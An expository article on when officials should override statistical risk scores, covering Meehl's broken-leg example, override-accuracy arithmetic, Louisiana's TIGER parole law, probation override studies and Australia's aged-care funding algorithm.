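# When humans should override model outputs because decisive facts fall outside the inputs

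## What it means for a decisive fact to lie outside a model's inputs

Parole boards, hospitals, courts and banks use statistical models to help decide many individual cases. Such a model takes a fixed list of recorded facts about a person, called inputs, and computes an output, which may be a score, a probability or a recommendation. A human official usually makes the final decision and may override the output by departing from it. The override rate is the share of outputs that people override. An old argument for allowing overrides is that the official can sometimes see a fact that is missing from the inputs and changes the answer.

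The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave this argument its standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist who studies leisure has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. For Professor X, it gives a probability of 84% this Friday, based on his occupation, age, ethnicity and ideally his own past habits. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so nobody would still believe the 84%. Psychologists call this "the broken leg case", the name Grove and Meehl (1996) use when they retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

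The broken leg is an outside fact, meaning a fact about the case that the decision-maker can know but the model's inputs do not contain. Most outside facts are unimportant, such as the colour of the professor's front door. In a broken-leg case, the outside fact is rare, plain and decisive, so a generally good formula goes wrong. Economists use a wider term, private information, for everything the human knows about a case that is not in the model's inputs. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats it as an extra variable that the person observes in addition to whatever the algorithm passes on. Private information includes rumours, first impressions and mistakes as well as broken legs, and the person who holds it may not be able to tell them apart.

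### How a score can be right on average and wrong about one person

The simplest scores are counts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence, the man's age and how many earlier offences he had, and counted how many were favourable for each man. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

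Later designers gave the factors weights. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes linear models, in which a score has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where each x is an input and each w is its weight. Dawes calls a linear model proper when its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome. A modern machine-learning model replaces the sum with a much more complicated function, but two people with the same inputs still get the same output, as they did with Burgess's count.

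Recht bases his account of Meehl on this property. Let x be a person's full list of inputs, and let q(x) be the fraction of people with those inputs for whom the outcome occurs. Suppose we score forecasts by their average squared distance from what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Then no function of x can score better than one that forecasts q(x) for everyone with inputs x.

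Suppose 1,000 people share Professor X's inputs and 840 of them go to the cinema. Twenty have a broken leg, and none of those twenty goes. Among the other 980, the true rate is 840/980, or about 86%. The formula's 84% is exactly right for the whole group, slightly low for the 980 and far too high for the twenty. The formula is still perfectly calibrated, because calibration requires only that about 84% of the cases given a probability of 84% turn out positive. Good calibration therefore doesn't prevent this kind of error, and neither does any measure of confidence that the model computes from the same inputs.

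In Meehl's example, the designer leaves such a fact out because it is rare. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no factors already divide a population into 1,024 groups. Each further factor doubles that number. If a fact turns up in only a handful of past cases, the designer has almost no data for estimating its weight. Insurers know of many facts that would refine their life tables but don't find it worth the trouble to collect them.

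Other facts are common but take a lot of work to record. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes the staff who send specialist medical teams to emergencies. Whether a team is free influences every dispatch. Teams regularly report their positions, but the dispatchers keep this information only in memory, along with their own estimates of when each team will be free for the next task. A model that read only the electronic record of the emergency call would lack this information, which its users have throughout the shift. A designer could in principle add it to the model's inputs.

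Being hard to encode is a weaker reason for leaving a fact out of a model's inputs than it once was. Grove and Meehl argued in 1996 that anyone who can write a fact down can also encode it, including a nurse's remark that a patient seems "withdrawn". Recht adds that large language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable facts keeps growing. Other facts are left out because the law prohibits their use. American law, for example, bars lenders from scoring applicants by race or religion. An official who overrides a score because of a barred fact is doing what the law forbids the model's designer to do, and the fact's predictive value does not excuse it.

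Finally, some facts do not exist yet when the model runs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention the old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of prison. Neither a formula nor a parole board can take these meetings into account on the day of the hearing. A supervising officer who hears about them a week later has information that the score does not include.

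To remedy much of this, the same three authors propose that designers add any variable practitioners believe matters to the model and see whether it predicts anything. "We urge that people use their heads to improve their models," they write. That works for facts that recur, such as the whereabouts of medical teams, but it works badly for facts that are individually rare. Grove and Meehl concede that there may be a great many of these, which together affect a sizeable group of people. Twenty broken-leg cases in a thousand may involve twenty unrelated misfortunes, most of which no designer would have thought to list.

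### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas

Meehl's broken leg example comes from a book whose main finding favoured formulas over expert judgement. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the evidence. The distinction doesn't depend on the kind of evidence, since a formula can include an interviewer's impression and a psychiatrist can consider test scores.

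*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's own count of between 16 and 20 relevant studies. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinical ones or better. Almost all the studies were about predicting success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl did not think these results warranted a sweeping generalisation yet.

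Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000. They counted a difference in accuracy as meaningful only if it was at least as large as the difference between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no field or type of expert in common. Clinicians' experience and training made little difference. Recht reports a separate 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinical judgement. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concluded that his early verdict "has stood up extremely well".

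The 136 studies are awkward for anyone defending overrides because a majority gave the clinicians everything that went into the formula and more information besides. No study gave the formula more than the clinician. In one of the early comparisons, by Theodore Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota from their high-school rank and one aptitude score. Counsellors had those two numbers, an interviewer's notes, several more tests, an eight-page form completed by the student, and a conversation with the student. Their predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, compared with .45 and .70 for the clerk's. If outside facts regularly made experts more accurate than formulas, studies of this design should show it.

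In some medical studies, doctors may have predicted better than a model because they had information it lacked. Dawes and colleagues cite a comparison in which an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may well have noticed valid signs that the score did not include. Dawes and colleagues add that a later version, APACHE-III, beat such judgements. Plausibly, the doctor did have useful extra information, and APACHE-III's better inputs made up for it. This would also explain why so few comparisons show that clinicians have better judgement, because when an expert with more information wins, nobody can tell whether the judgement or the information was responsible.

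Newer experiments in which people receive advice from an AI system have also had disappointing results. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a recent meta-analysis which found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that studies typically fail to find an advantage from combining the two. These averages pool many kinds of task and do not isolate the cases where the human had information that was unavailable to the AI.

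Recht thinks the contest between human judgment and statistical formulas is rigged, because scoring by average hit rate is bound to favor a method that tracks average rates, as a formula does. A person whose liberty or treatment is at stake cares about one case. This is a fair objection to judging all decisions by their averages, but it is much less help to an official who claims that a particular override is more accurate than the formula, because that kind of accuracy can be seen only over many cases. Meehl's answer to a clinician who insists that this case is different was to collect the occasions on which the clinician has felt that way and count how often the feeling was right.

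### When to use "our heads instead of the formula"

Meehl did not want to abolish clinicians. Part of his answer in the 1957 paper "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" concerns "stop" items, which are single facts, such as a hip cast, that outweigh everything else in the calculation. A designer who foresees such a fact can add a rule by hand that sets the chance of a cinema visit close to zero for anybody in a cast, without waiting for data on enough fractures to estimate a weight. The formula then handles the broken leg by itself, leaving people to handle the decisive facts that nobody foresaw.

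People too often think they have found a decisive fact that the model lacks. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. An expert and a formula have the same hit rate on cases where they agree, so an expert who was right in most of the disagreements would be more accurate overall. Studies show that experts are not more accurate overall, so Grove and Meehl conclude that most of the supposed exceptions must have been false.

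That conclusion is too strong, and Grove and Meehl qualify it themselves on the following page. Experts also disagree with formulas because they weight the same facts less well and apply those weights inconsistently from one day to the next. These disagreements could be numerous enough to outweigh a small number of excellent overrides based on real broken legs. If so, forbidding the broken-leg overrides would make the experts' record worse. Grove and Meehl recommend that experts accept the formula's general superiority and overrule it only in clear-cut cases, with a high threshold. They call this a very important research question and say they know of no study that addresses it.

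There is some evidence about what happens when people see a formula's output and may adjust it. In a study that Meehl describes in his book, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was of borderline significance. Seeing the predictions did help the poor predictors, who then did as well as the good ones. Dawes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which participants picked the winners of past awards for most valuable player in baseball. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it.

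### How many overrides must rest on a real broken leg

To see how high the threshold has to be, suppose an office uses a formula on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Twenty of them contain a decisive fact outside the formula's inputs, and the formula gets all twenty wrong. It gets 80% of the other 980 right, so without overrides it is right in 784 cases.

An official who overrides the formula in 18 of the 20 broken-leg cases gains 18 correct decisions. The same official also overrides it in some ordinary cases, mistaking them for broken-leg cases. In a yes-or-no problem, an override reverses the formula's answer. That answer is right in 80% of ordinary cases, so each needless override loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct decisions on average. Thirty needless overrides therefore cancel the entire gain, since 18 / 0.6 = 30. At that point, 18 of the official's 48 overrides, or 37.5%, are real broken-leg cases.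 If the share is any lower, the office would do better with no overrides.

| Needless overrides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Share of overrides that rest on a real broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 802 | 100% |
| 10 | 796 | 64% |
| 30 | 784 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 742 | 15% |

An official can catch nine in ten broken legs, needlessly override the model in only about 3% of the 980 ordinary cases, or thirty times, and still add nothing. This happens because broken legs are rare. Ordinary cases outnumber them 49 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false exceptions than there are real ones.

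The example is also consistent with Grove and Meehl's rule that overrides must be right more often than not. At the break-even point, the 18 overrides for real broken legs are right, and 6 of the 30 needless overrides are right by luck, for a total of 24 out of 48, exactly half. An official looking back on those 48 cases would find 24 successes and could easily take them as evidence of skill.

If the formula is right with probability a on ordinary cases, where a is above one half, a needless override loses 2a − 1 correct decisions on average, and the break-even share is (2a − 1)/2a. That share is about 17% for a formula that is right 60% of the time and about 44% for one that is right 90% of the time, so an official should be surer before overriding a more accurate formula.

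The calculation rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that needless overrides are spread evenly over the ordinary cases. An official who overrides mostly where the formula is little better than chance loses much less with each needless override. The second is that all mistakes do equal harm. If a missed broken leg did five times the harm of an ordinary error, the break-even share would fall from 37.5% to about 11%. An office using this reasoning needs to estimate where needless overrides fall and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and it needs to record the reason for each override.

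*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formalizes Meehl's idea. Let x mean that a disease is present, a that the algorithm reports it, and h that the doctor, judging independently, reports it. The paper's "Broken Leg" condition is that Pr(x ∧ ¬a ∧ h) > 0 and Pr(¬x ∧ a ∧ ¬h) > 0. This means that the doctor sometimes finds a disease the algorithm misses, and sometimes correctly reports no disease when the algorithm raises a false alarm. The condition is much easier to meet than Meehl's story suggests, because it counts every disagreement in which the doctor is right, whether the doctor knew an outside fact, read the same scan more carefully or guessed. Meeting it shows that useful overrides are possible, but not whether a doctor can identify them.

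### Four tests for a justified override

Grove and Meehl explain why the hip cast is so convincing. It combines two near-certainties: anyone can verify the cast by looking, and universal experience confirms that people in hip casts stay put. Two further conditions follow from the way a score works. Together they give four tests for an override that appeals to an outside fact:

1. The fact is absent from the inputs and from their proxies.
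2. Somebody has observed it reliably.
3. Its link to the predicted outcome is strong and known.
4. It bears on the outcome that the model predicts, and not on something else.

An input can act as a proxy for a fact that nobody entered. Suppose that a parole formula counts drug convictions but not drug use. An official who raises the risk estimate because a prisoner used heroin is partly counting the convictions twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of redundancy "informational overlap" and measures the value of an AI system's information by what it adds to what the human already knows. Likewise, an outside fact is worth only what it adds to the score, which may be very little even if the formula has no entry for it.

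An impression that someone is dangerous is an inference, not a reliable observation. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania's parole board, whose interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects after a meeting. None of the ratings predicted whether the man would fail on parole within a year; the largest correlation was .06. Among men convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of "assaultive potential" correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45. The study has a weakness called selective labels, which means that outcomes are visible only for people who received one decision, in this case release. The interviewers may have judged the men they kept in prison well, and nobody could check. However, that group was small, since the board granted parole in about 85% of its decisions.

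Most facts outside a model's inputs lack a strong, known link to the outcome. While he was on the admissions committee of the psychology department at the University of Oregon, Dawes told his colleagues that a formula had screened out the weakest applicants. He then secretly passed on any rejected applicant who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the line with some special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. The strengths were real and lay outside the inputs, but they were not decisive, because a good reference letter does not set an applicant apart from everyone else with the same score the way a hip cast does.

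The same fact can be decisive for one predicted outcome and irrelevant to another. A broken leg rules out a trip to the cinema, but it doesn't rule out the professor watching a film at home and may even make that more likely. An official who overrides a forecast of reoffending because the original crime was appalling is usually judging what the prisoner deserves rather than predicting what he will do.

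Officials may reject a score for three other reasons that look similar but need different treatment. First, an input may be wrong, as when a clerk types 75 for a man of 57. Somebody should correct the entry and run the model again, since an override would discard everything the other inputs contribute. Second, the software may add up correct inputs wrongly. The same fault has probably spoiled other people's scores, which an override in one case will not repair. Third, two officials may accept the same 20% risk of reoffending but disagree about whether it is too high for release. This is a disagreement about values that further facts about the prisoner need not settle, and it should be argued out when the agency sets its threshold. An agency that records all of these as overrides cannot learn from its records whether its staff are good at spotting decisive facts outside the model's inputs.

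### Following too readily and distrusting too readily

People can trust models too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite available evidence against it. Experiments have found it in doctors who read scans with an AI system's advice. The opposite is undue distrust, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2014 when they described people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Campagner and colleagues sort individual cases by who was right. When the human was right at first but the AI and the final decision were wrong, they call the result detrimental over-reliance and associate it with automation bias. An override is detrimental if the human kept to a wrong judgement against correct advice, and corrective if the human kept to a right judgement against wrong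 advice. They list algorithmic aversion as the bias that favours corrective overrides. A habitually distrustful official will sometimes be right, so one good outcome does not show that the official had a good reason. Their analysis of seven clinical case studies also found a "dominance trap", in which an algorithm's much greater accuracy could make people less likely to correct it. Even a very good formula will meet some cases, say twenty in a thousand, where a decisive fact such as a broken leg lies outside its inputs, and the people who work with it may be the least likely to look for them.

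## Louisiana's parole score and the overrides other prison systems allow

In July 2024, prison officials in Louisiana told Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, that he was no longer eligible for parole. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges, and the parole board was due to hear his case that September. The news organisation ProPublica, working with the local newsroom Verite News, reported in 2025 that he had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had made up a room for him in New Orleans. But a computerised score called TIGER put him at moderate risk of reoffending, and a new state law allowed hearings only for prisoners rated low risk.

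### What TIGER was built for

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 programme to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer and one of its creators, told ProPublica that the prisons were meant to give the people at highest risk a great deal of addiction counselling, therapy and job training. A high score was therefore a reason to give someone more help before release.

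LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) praises the tool, whose designers had 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. They put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. Between 42% and 47% of parolees in the state went back to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would go back would have been right 53% to 58% of the time. The old form was only slightly more accurate than that, and TIGER is much more accurate. But overall accuracy doesn't measure how many people with a moderate rating go back to prison, which is the figure that matters most to Alexander.

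The parole board began using TIGER scores in 2018, as one consideration among several. Low scores helped some prisoners win parole, and LSU law students cited them when arguing for their clients' release.

ProPublica lists most of TIGER's inputs: the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Parole violations weigh heavily, and Alexander had broken his parole after a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. A prisoner cannot change any of these facts. The inputs include nothing about what someone has done in prison to reform, and ProPublica's list does not include eyesight or mobility. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, argues that counting work history penalises people from places with few jobs. She also argues that counting drug convictions penalises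 Black people, because the police arrest them for drug use more often than white people, although both groups use drugs at about the same rate.

### How the 2024 law took the decision away from the board

The bar comes from the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which took effect on 1 August 2024 as part of Governor Jeff Landry's campaign against early release. *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the legislature's official summary, lists five conditions for parole. A prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, spent 100 hours in pre-release classes where the prison offers them, finished any applicable drug treatment, and either completed a course in literacy, basic education or job skills or earned a high-school equivalency certificate. The fifth condition is a low-risk rating from an instrument the corrections secretary has approved.

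Because a prisoner must meet all five conditions, good conduct is necessary but cannot make up for a moderate score. Before 2024, the low-risk rating appears to have been a condition only for parole by majority vote, and the board could release prisoners with higher ratings by unanimous vote. Now parole requires both a unanimous vote and a low rating. The act does not name TIGER, so the secretary could approve a different instrument without a new law.

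The board can still refuse parole to a prisoner with a low score, and a single vote is enough to do so. It can also withdraw a parole it has already granted, for any reason it thinks appropriate, until the prisoner leaves custody. The law therefore lets the board override the score only to keep someone in prison. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

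Prisoners who do not meet the low-risk condition might still be eligible for medical parole, which Louisiana offers separately to those who are permanently disabled or terminally ill. The 2024 act has no exception for illness or disability and does not mention medical parole, so it is unclear from the wording whether the condition applies to medical parole too. ProPublica does not report that Alexander sought medical parole. His daughter said that he had one eye, diabetes and poor circulation, and his family feared he would die before his sentence ended.

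About 13,000 of the state's prisoners, nearly half, have a moderate or high rating, though some would not be eligible for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect.

The cancelled hearings explain only part of that fall. They come to about 16 a month, and the board had been granting parole in about half of its hearings, so they might have produced eight of the 26 paroles lost each month. Other prisoners with moderate scores never got a hearing date. The law also reduced the number of paroles by requiring unanimous votes and three years of good conduct instead of one, and by making many prisoners wait up to five years to reapply.

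Paroles remained low in a later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News, which counted 185 in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier rate of success, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, so the board also became much less likely to release the people it did see. Landry had by then appointed five of its seven members. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, attributes the fall to harder cases, saying that a 2017 law had made many more people eligible and that most of them had already left prison by 2024. The Louisiana Legislature revised the rules on parole eligibility again in *House Bill No. 208* (2025), but the later ProPublica report still lists a low-risk score as a requirement.

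The bar applies to people who were already in prison. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) describes a companion law that abolishes parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024.

### The state's reasons and the constitutional objection

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a Senate committee that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release, and that a score would sort applications efficiently. The board's annual reports provide little evidence for this, since it heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Landry argued more broadly, calling the "revolving door" of release and return an insult to crime victims and blaming lenient sentences for violent crime. These are arguments for releasing fewer people, but they do not explain why the board should be unable to act on what it knows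 about a prisoner that the score leaves out.

Several legal scholars think the law may be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the crime. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago Law School argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. On that view, Louisiana has increased the punishment of people like Alexander by making their parole depend on a score that good behaviour cannot lower.

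### The prisoner who got his hearing

Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. In 2012 a court sentenced him to 40 years for several drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. At his hearing in 2021, the prison's warden praised his efforts to overcome his addictions and said he kept taking classes after they stopped earning him time off his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether the risk instrument might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober, was working full time as a truck driver, and had not broken the terms of his parole.

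The decision was reasonable, but its good outcome is weak evidence that the board could spot exceptions. ProPublica illustrates the limits of such scores with a group in which 40 out of 100 people reoffend. A board that released people from that group at random would still be right 60% of the time. Statewide figures are only a little more informative. Five years after release, 22.2% of people who left on parole had reoffended, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. Good choices by the board would produce a gap like this, but so might supervision on parole or the board's use of the scores.

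### Does blindness settle the risk?

Alexander's disabilities easily pass two of the tests for a justified override, because anybody can observe them and none of the inputs ProPublica lists is a proxy for them. It is much less clear that they are strongly linked to the outcome TIGER predicts. LSU describes recidivism as a return to prison within five years, which can follow a robbery, a drug sale or a broken condition of parole. A nearly blind man in a wheelchair is very unlikely to rob someone in the street. He can still possess drugs, sell them from a house, or drink when his parole officer has told him not to, and his record consists of offences and violations of this kind. His disabilities are therefore close to a broken-leg case for a forecast of violence, but not for a forecast of any return to prison.

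Illness can even raise the risk. *The case for transitional services and programs for older adults reentering society*, a review of services in US prison systems, describes how poor sight, hearing and mobility make it harder for older people to get documents, transport and medication after release. Someone who misses appointments for lack of transport may break the conditions of his parole. The review also reports that 45% of older people with cognitive impairment are rearrested within six months, compared with 21% of those without it. ProPublica does not report that Alexander has cognitive impairment, but the figures are a reason not to assume that a sick prisoner is safe to release.

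His age is better evidence in his favour. *Older Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offenses*, a literature review, found 44 studies of ageing and reoffending, and in all of them reoffending became less likely with age. Another review, *Sex Offender Recidivism*, reports that some risk tools gave biased estimates for older people because their designers had relied on data about younger ones. Both reviews are about sexual offences, so they support a conclusion about a drug offender only by analogy, though crime in general also declines after adolescence. If TIGER gives too little weight to being 70, it is probably wrong about many other elderly prisoners, and its designers should correct the formula for all of them.

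A board with discretion could have concluded that Alexander's risk was somewhat lower than his score implied. It could also have considered what he was at risk of doing. A relapse into drug use by a disabled man of 70 does much less harm than an assault, but the score counts both as failures if they lead to prison. A board might therefore accept the moderate rating as accurate and still think the risk worth taking. That is more a value judgement than a correction of the forecast, and the 2024 law rules it out too.

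### When officers may override in writing

Many other systems let staff depart from a risk score if they record why, as judges may with bail scores in some American courts. Nova Scotia Correctional Services, for example, lets probation officers adjust a person's risk level up or down if they enter a detailed explanation in the electronic file. Australia's home-care system, by contrast, banned overrides. Researchers can compare written overrides with what people later did, and most of the results are discouraging.

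The largest studies are of US federal probation officers, who supervise people after prison or instead of it. These officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores people from 0 to 18 based on 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and uses the score to assign one of four risk levels. An officer who chooses a different level needs a supervisor's approval. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten examined 58,524 assessments in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and 98% of the overrides raised the person's risk level.

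About two-thirds of the overrides followed categories in official policy, mostly sex offences. The rest were discretionary, and officers had to justify them in writing. They cited drug or alcohol problems in 35% of these discretionary overrides, failure to comply with rules in 17%, location monitoring in 13%, employment in 12%, criminal history in 11%, unpaid financial penalties in 10% and physical health in fewer than one in ten. Very few of these reasons look like decisive facts outside the PCRA's inputs. Drug problems, employment and criminal history are already inputs, so officers were partly counting them twice. Location monitoring and financial penalties make more work for the officer but are poor evidence that someone will commit a crime.

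To see whether officers had improved the forecasts, the study compared arrest rates over the following year:

| Original level | Level the officer chose | People | Arrest rate within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low (no override) | 17,881 | 4.0% |
| Low | High | 1,272 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | Low | 62 | 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | Low/moderate (no override) | 21,593 | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate | High | 1,157 | 10.8% |
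| Moderate | Low/moderate | 20 | 10.0% |
| Moderate | Moderate (no override) | 10,197 | 21.0% |
| Moderate | High | 907 | 21.0% |
| High | High (no override) | 3,350 | 32.0% |

People whom officers moved up to high risk were later arrested at the rate of their original level. Low-risk people moved to the high level had 3.1 contacts a month with their officers, compared with 1.1 for those left at low risk, and overridden people also received more treatment. The extra supervision might have hidden some real danger, but it would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly at three different levels, which seems unlikely.

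The few people whom officers moved down did about as well as their new level implied. An override in Alexander's favour would also have lowered the level. But the two groups contain only 82 people and about six arrests between them, so this is only weak evidence that officers choose better when they lower a level.

Four years later, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 259,571 people. Officers overrode 10.6% of the assessments, and again nearly always raised the level. More than half of the reasons they gave for discretionary overrides cited facts that the PCRA already measured. The study measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that someone who was rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who was not, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Among people with overrides, the AUC for rearrest within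 two years fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the adjusted ones. Most of the drop came from the policy on sex offences, which moved nearly everyone it covered to the top level and so stopped distinguishing between them. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63.

The same study still advises against banning overrides. Officers who cannot override a score may enter false answers to get the level they want, which would corrupt the inputs and hide the disagreement. The study cites developers of such tools, who advise that overrides should stay below 10% of assessments, and perhaps below 2% or 3%.

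Canadian officers often use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which calculates a score from 43 items. Before officers decide whether to override the score, the form prompts them to consider facts that do not count towards it, such as mental health, money problems and past victimisation. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018), named after Meehl's example, covers 3,646 people on probation or released from custody. Officers overrode 237 of their scores (6.5%). Unusually, most of these overrides were lenient, with 144 lowering the risk level and 93 raising it. The AUC for the overridden cases still fell, so a tendency to raise levels cannot be the only reason overrides do badly.

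Officers may override a score for purposes other than prediction. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) examined the circumstances behind overrides among 15,744 people in Quebec. Overrides were rare and occurred under a few specific combinations of circumstances. The study attributes them to a gap between the predicted risk and how officers thought a person needed to be managed. It also describes earlier research in which overrides clustered just beside the cut-off between two levels. An officer who wants closer supervision for someone may find it easiest to raise a borderline score.

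Other Canadian results are similar. In Ontario, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that staff overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, that 94.1% of the overrides raised the risk level, and that the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in Quebec and found overrides in 32.5% of cases, almost all of them upwards, with no gain in accuracy. The main exception is a small study, cited by Frechette and Lussier, in which 19 overrides improved the predictions.

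### Better supervision or better prediction?

A study from Georgia appears to favour overrides. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 16,140 people on parole whose risk scores suggested one of three levels of supervision. Officers overrode the score in about 24% of cases, choosing a stricter level in 1,849 and a more lenient one in 1,959. The data do not include the officers' reasons, but stricter overrides were more common for people with violent convictions. The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cut-off. The rate of rearrest within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower after stricter overrides than for similar people whose officers followed the score. The rate did not clearly differ after lenient overrides.

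Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify the people who benefit from closer supervision. That may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak. Although the state assigned officers to parolees at random, the officers chose whose scores to override. People who received stricter overrides had fewer earlier arrests for drug and property crimes and had served longer in prison. The estimated benefit shrinks as the study adjusts for many such differences, and unrecorded differences could account for some of what remains.

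The benefit, if real, comes from supervising people differently and does not show that officers predicted better. Near the cut-offs, people whose officers moved them down from the middle level had a rearrest rate of 62.4%, almost the same as the 63.3% for people who stayed at that level and well above the 54.5% for those whom the score itself placed at the lowest level. These lenient overrides were wrong as forecasts, but they may have been good decisions because they saved officers' time with no clear increase in rearrests. Louisiana's board faced a different choice, between parole and prison. Georgia's figures cannot show how well a board would make that choice, because they cover only people who had already been released.

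## Care algorithms that assessors may not or do not overrule

On 1 November 2025 the Australian government launched Support at Home, a programme in which an algorithm decides how much money an older person receives for continuing help at home, such as cleaning, personal care and nursing. The algorithm is part of a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Georgia's parole officers could depart from a risk score they thought was wrong, but an Australian assessor who has spent hours with someone and thinks the funding level is plainly wrong has no legal power to change it.

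### From the home visit to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of IAT assessments are done by phone and that a complex case can take up to three hours.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) sets out the steps. The assessor records the person's consent, may carry over answers from an earlier assessment, enters up to ten health conditions and works through questions with fixed answers. For example, the assessor records whether someone can get to places beyond walking distance by choosing "without help", "with some help" or "completely unable". Some answers bring up further questions or one of 11 clinical instruments, which are standard tests of memory, depression, continence, mobility and the like.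 An assessor without clinical training needs a clinical supervisor for some of these questions. At the bottom of each page, the assessor ticks a box to confirm that the information is correct.

The algorithm runs once the assessor has finalised the answers. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed rules to those answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override*, an internal document released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how well the person's current arrangements meet the resulting needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and arrangements.

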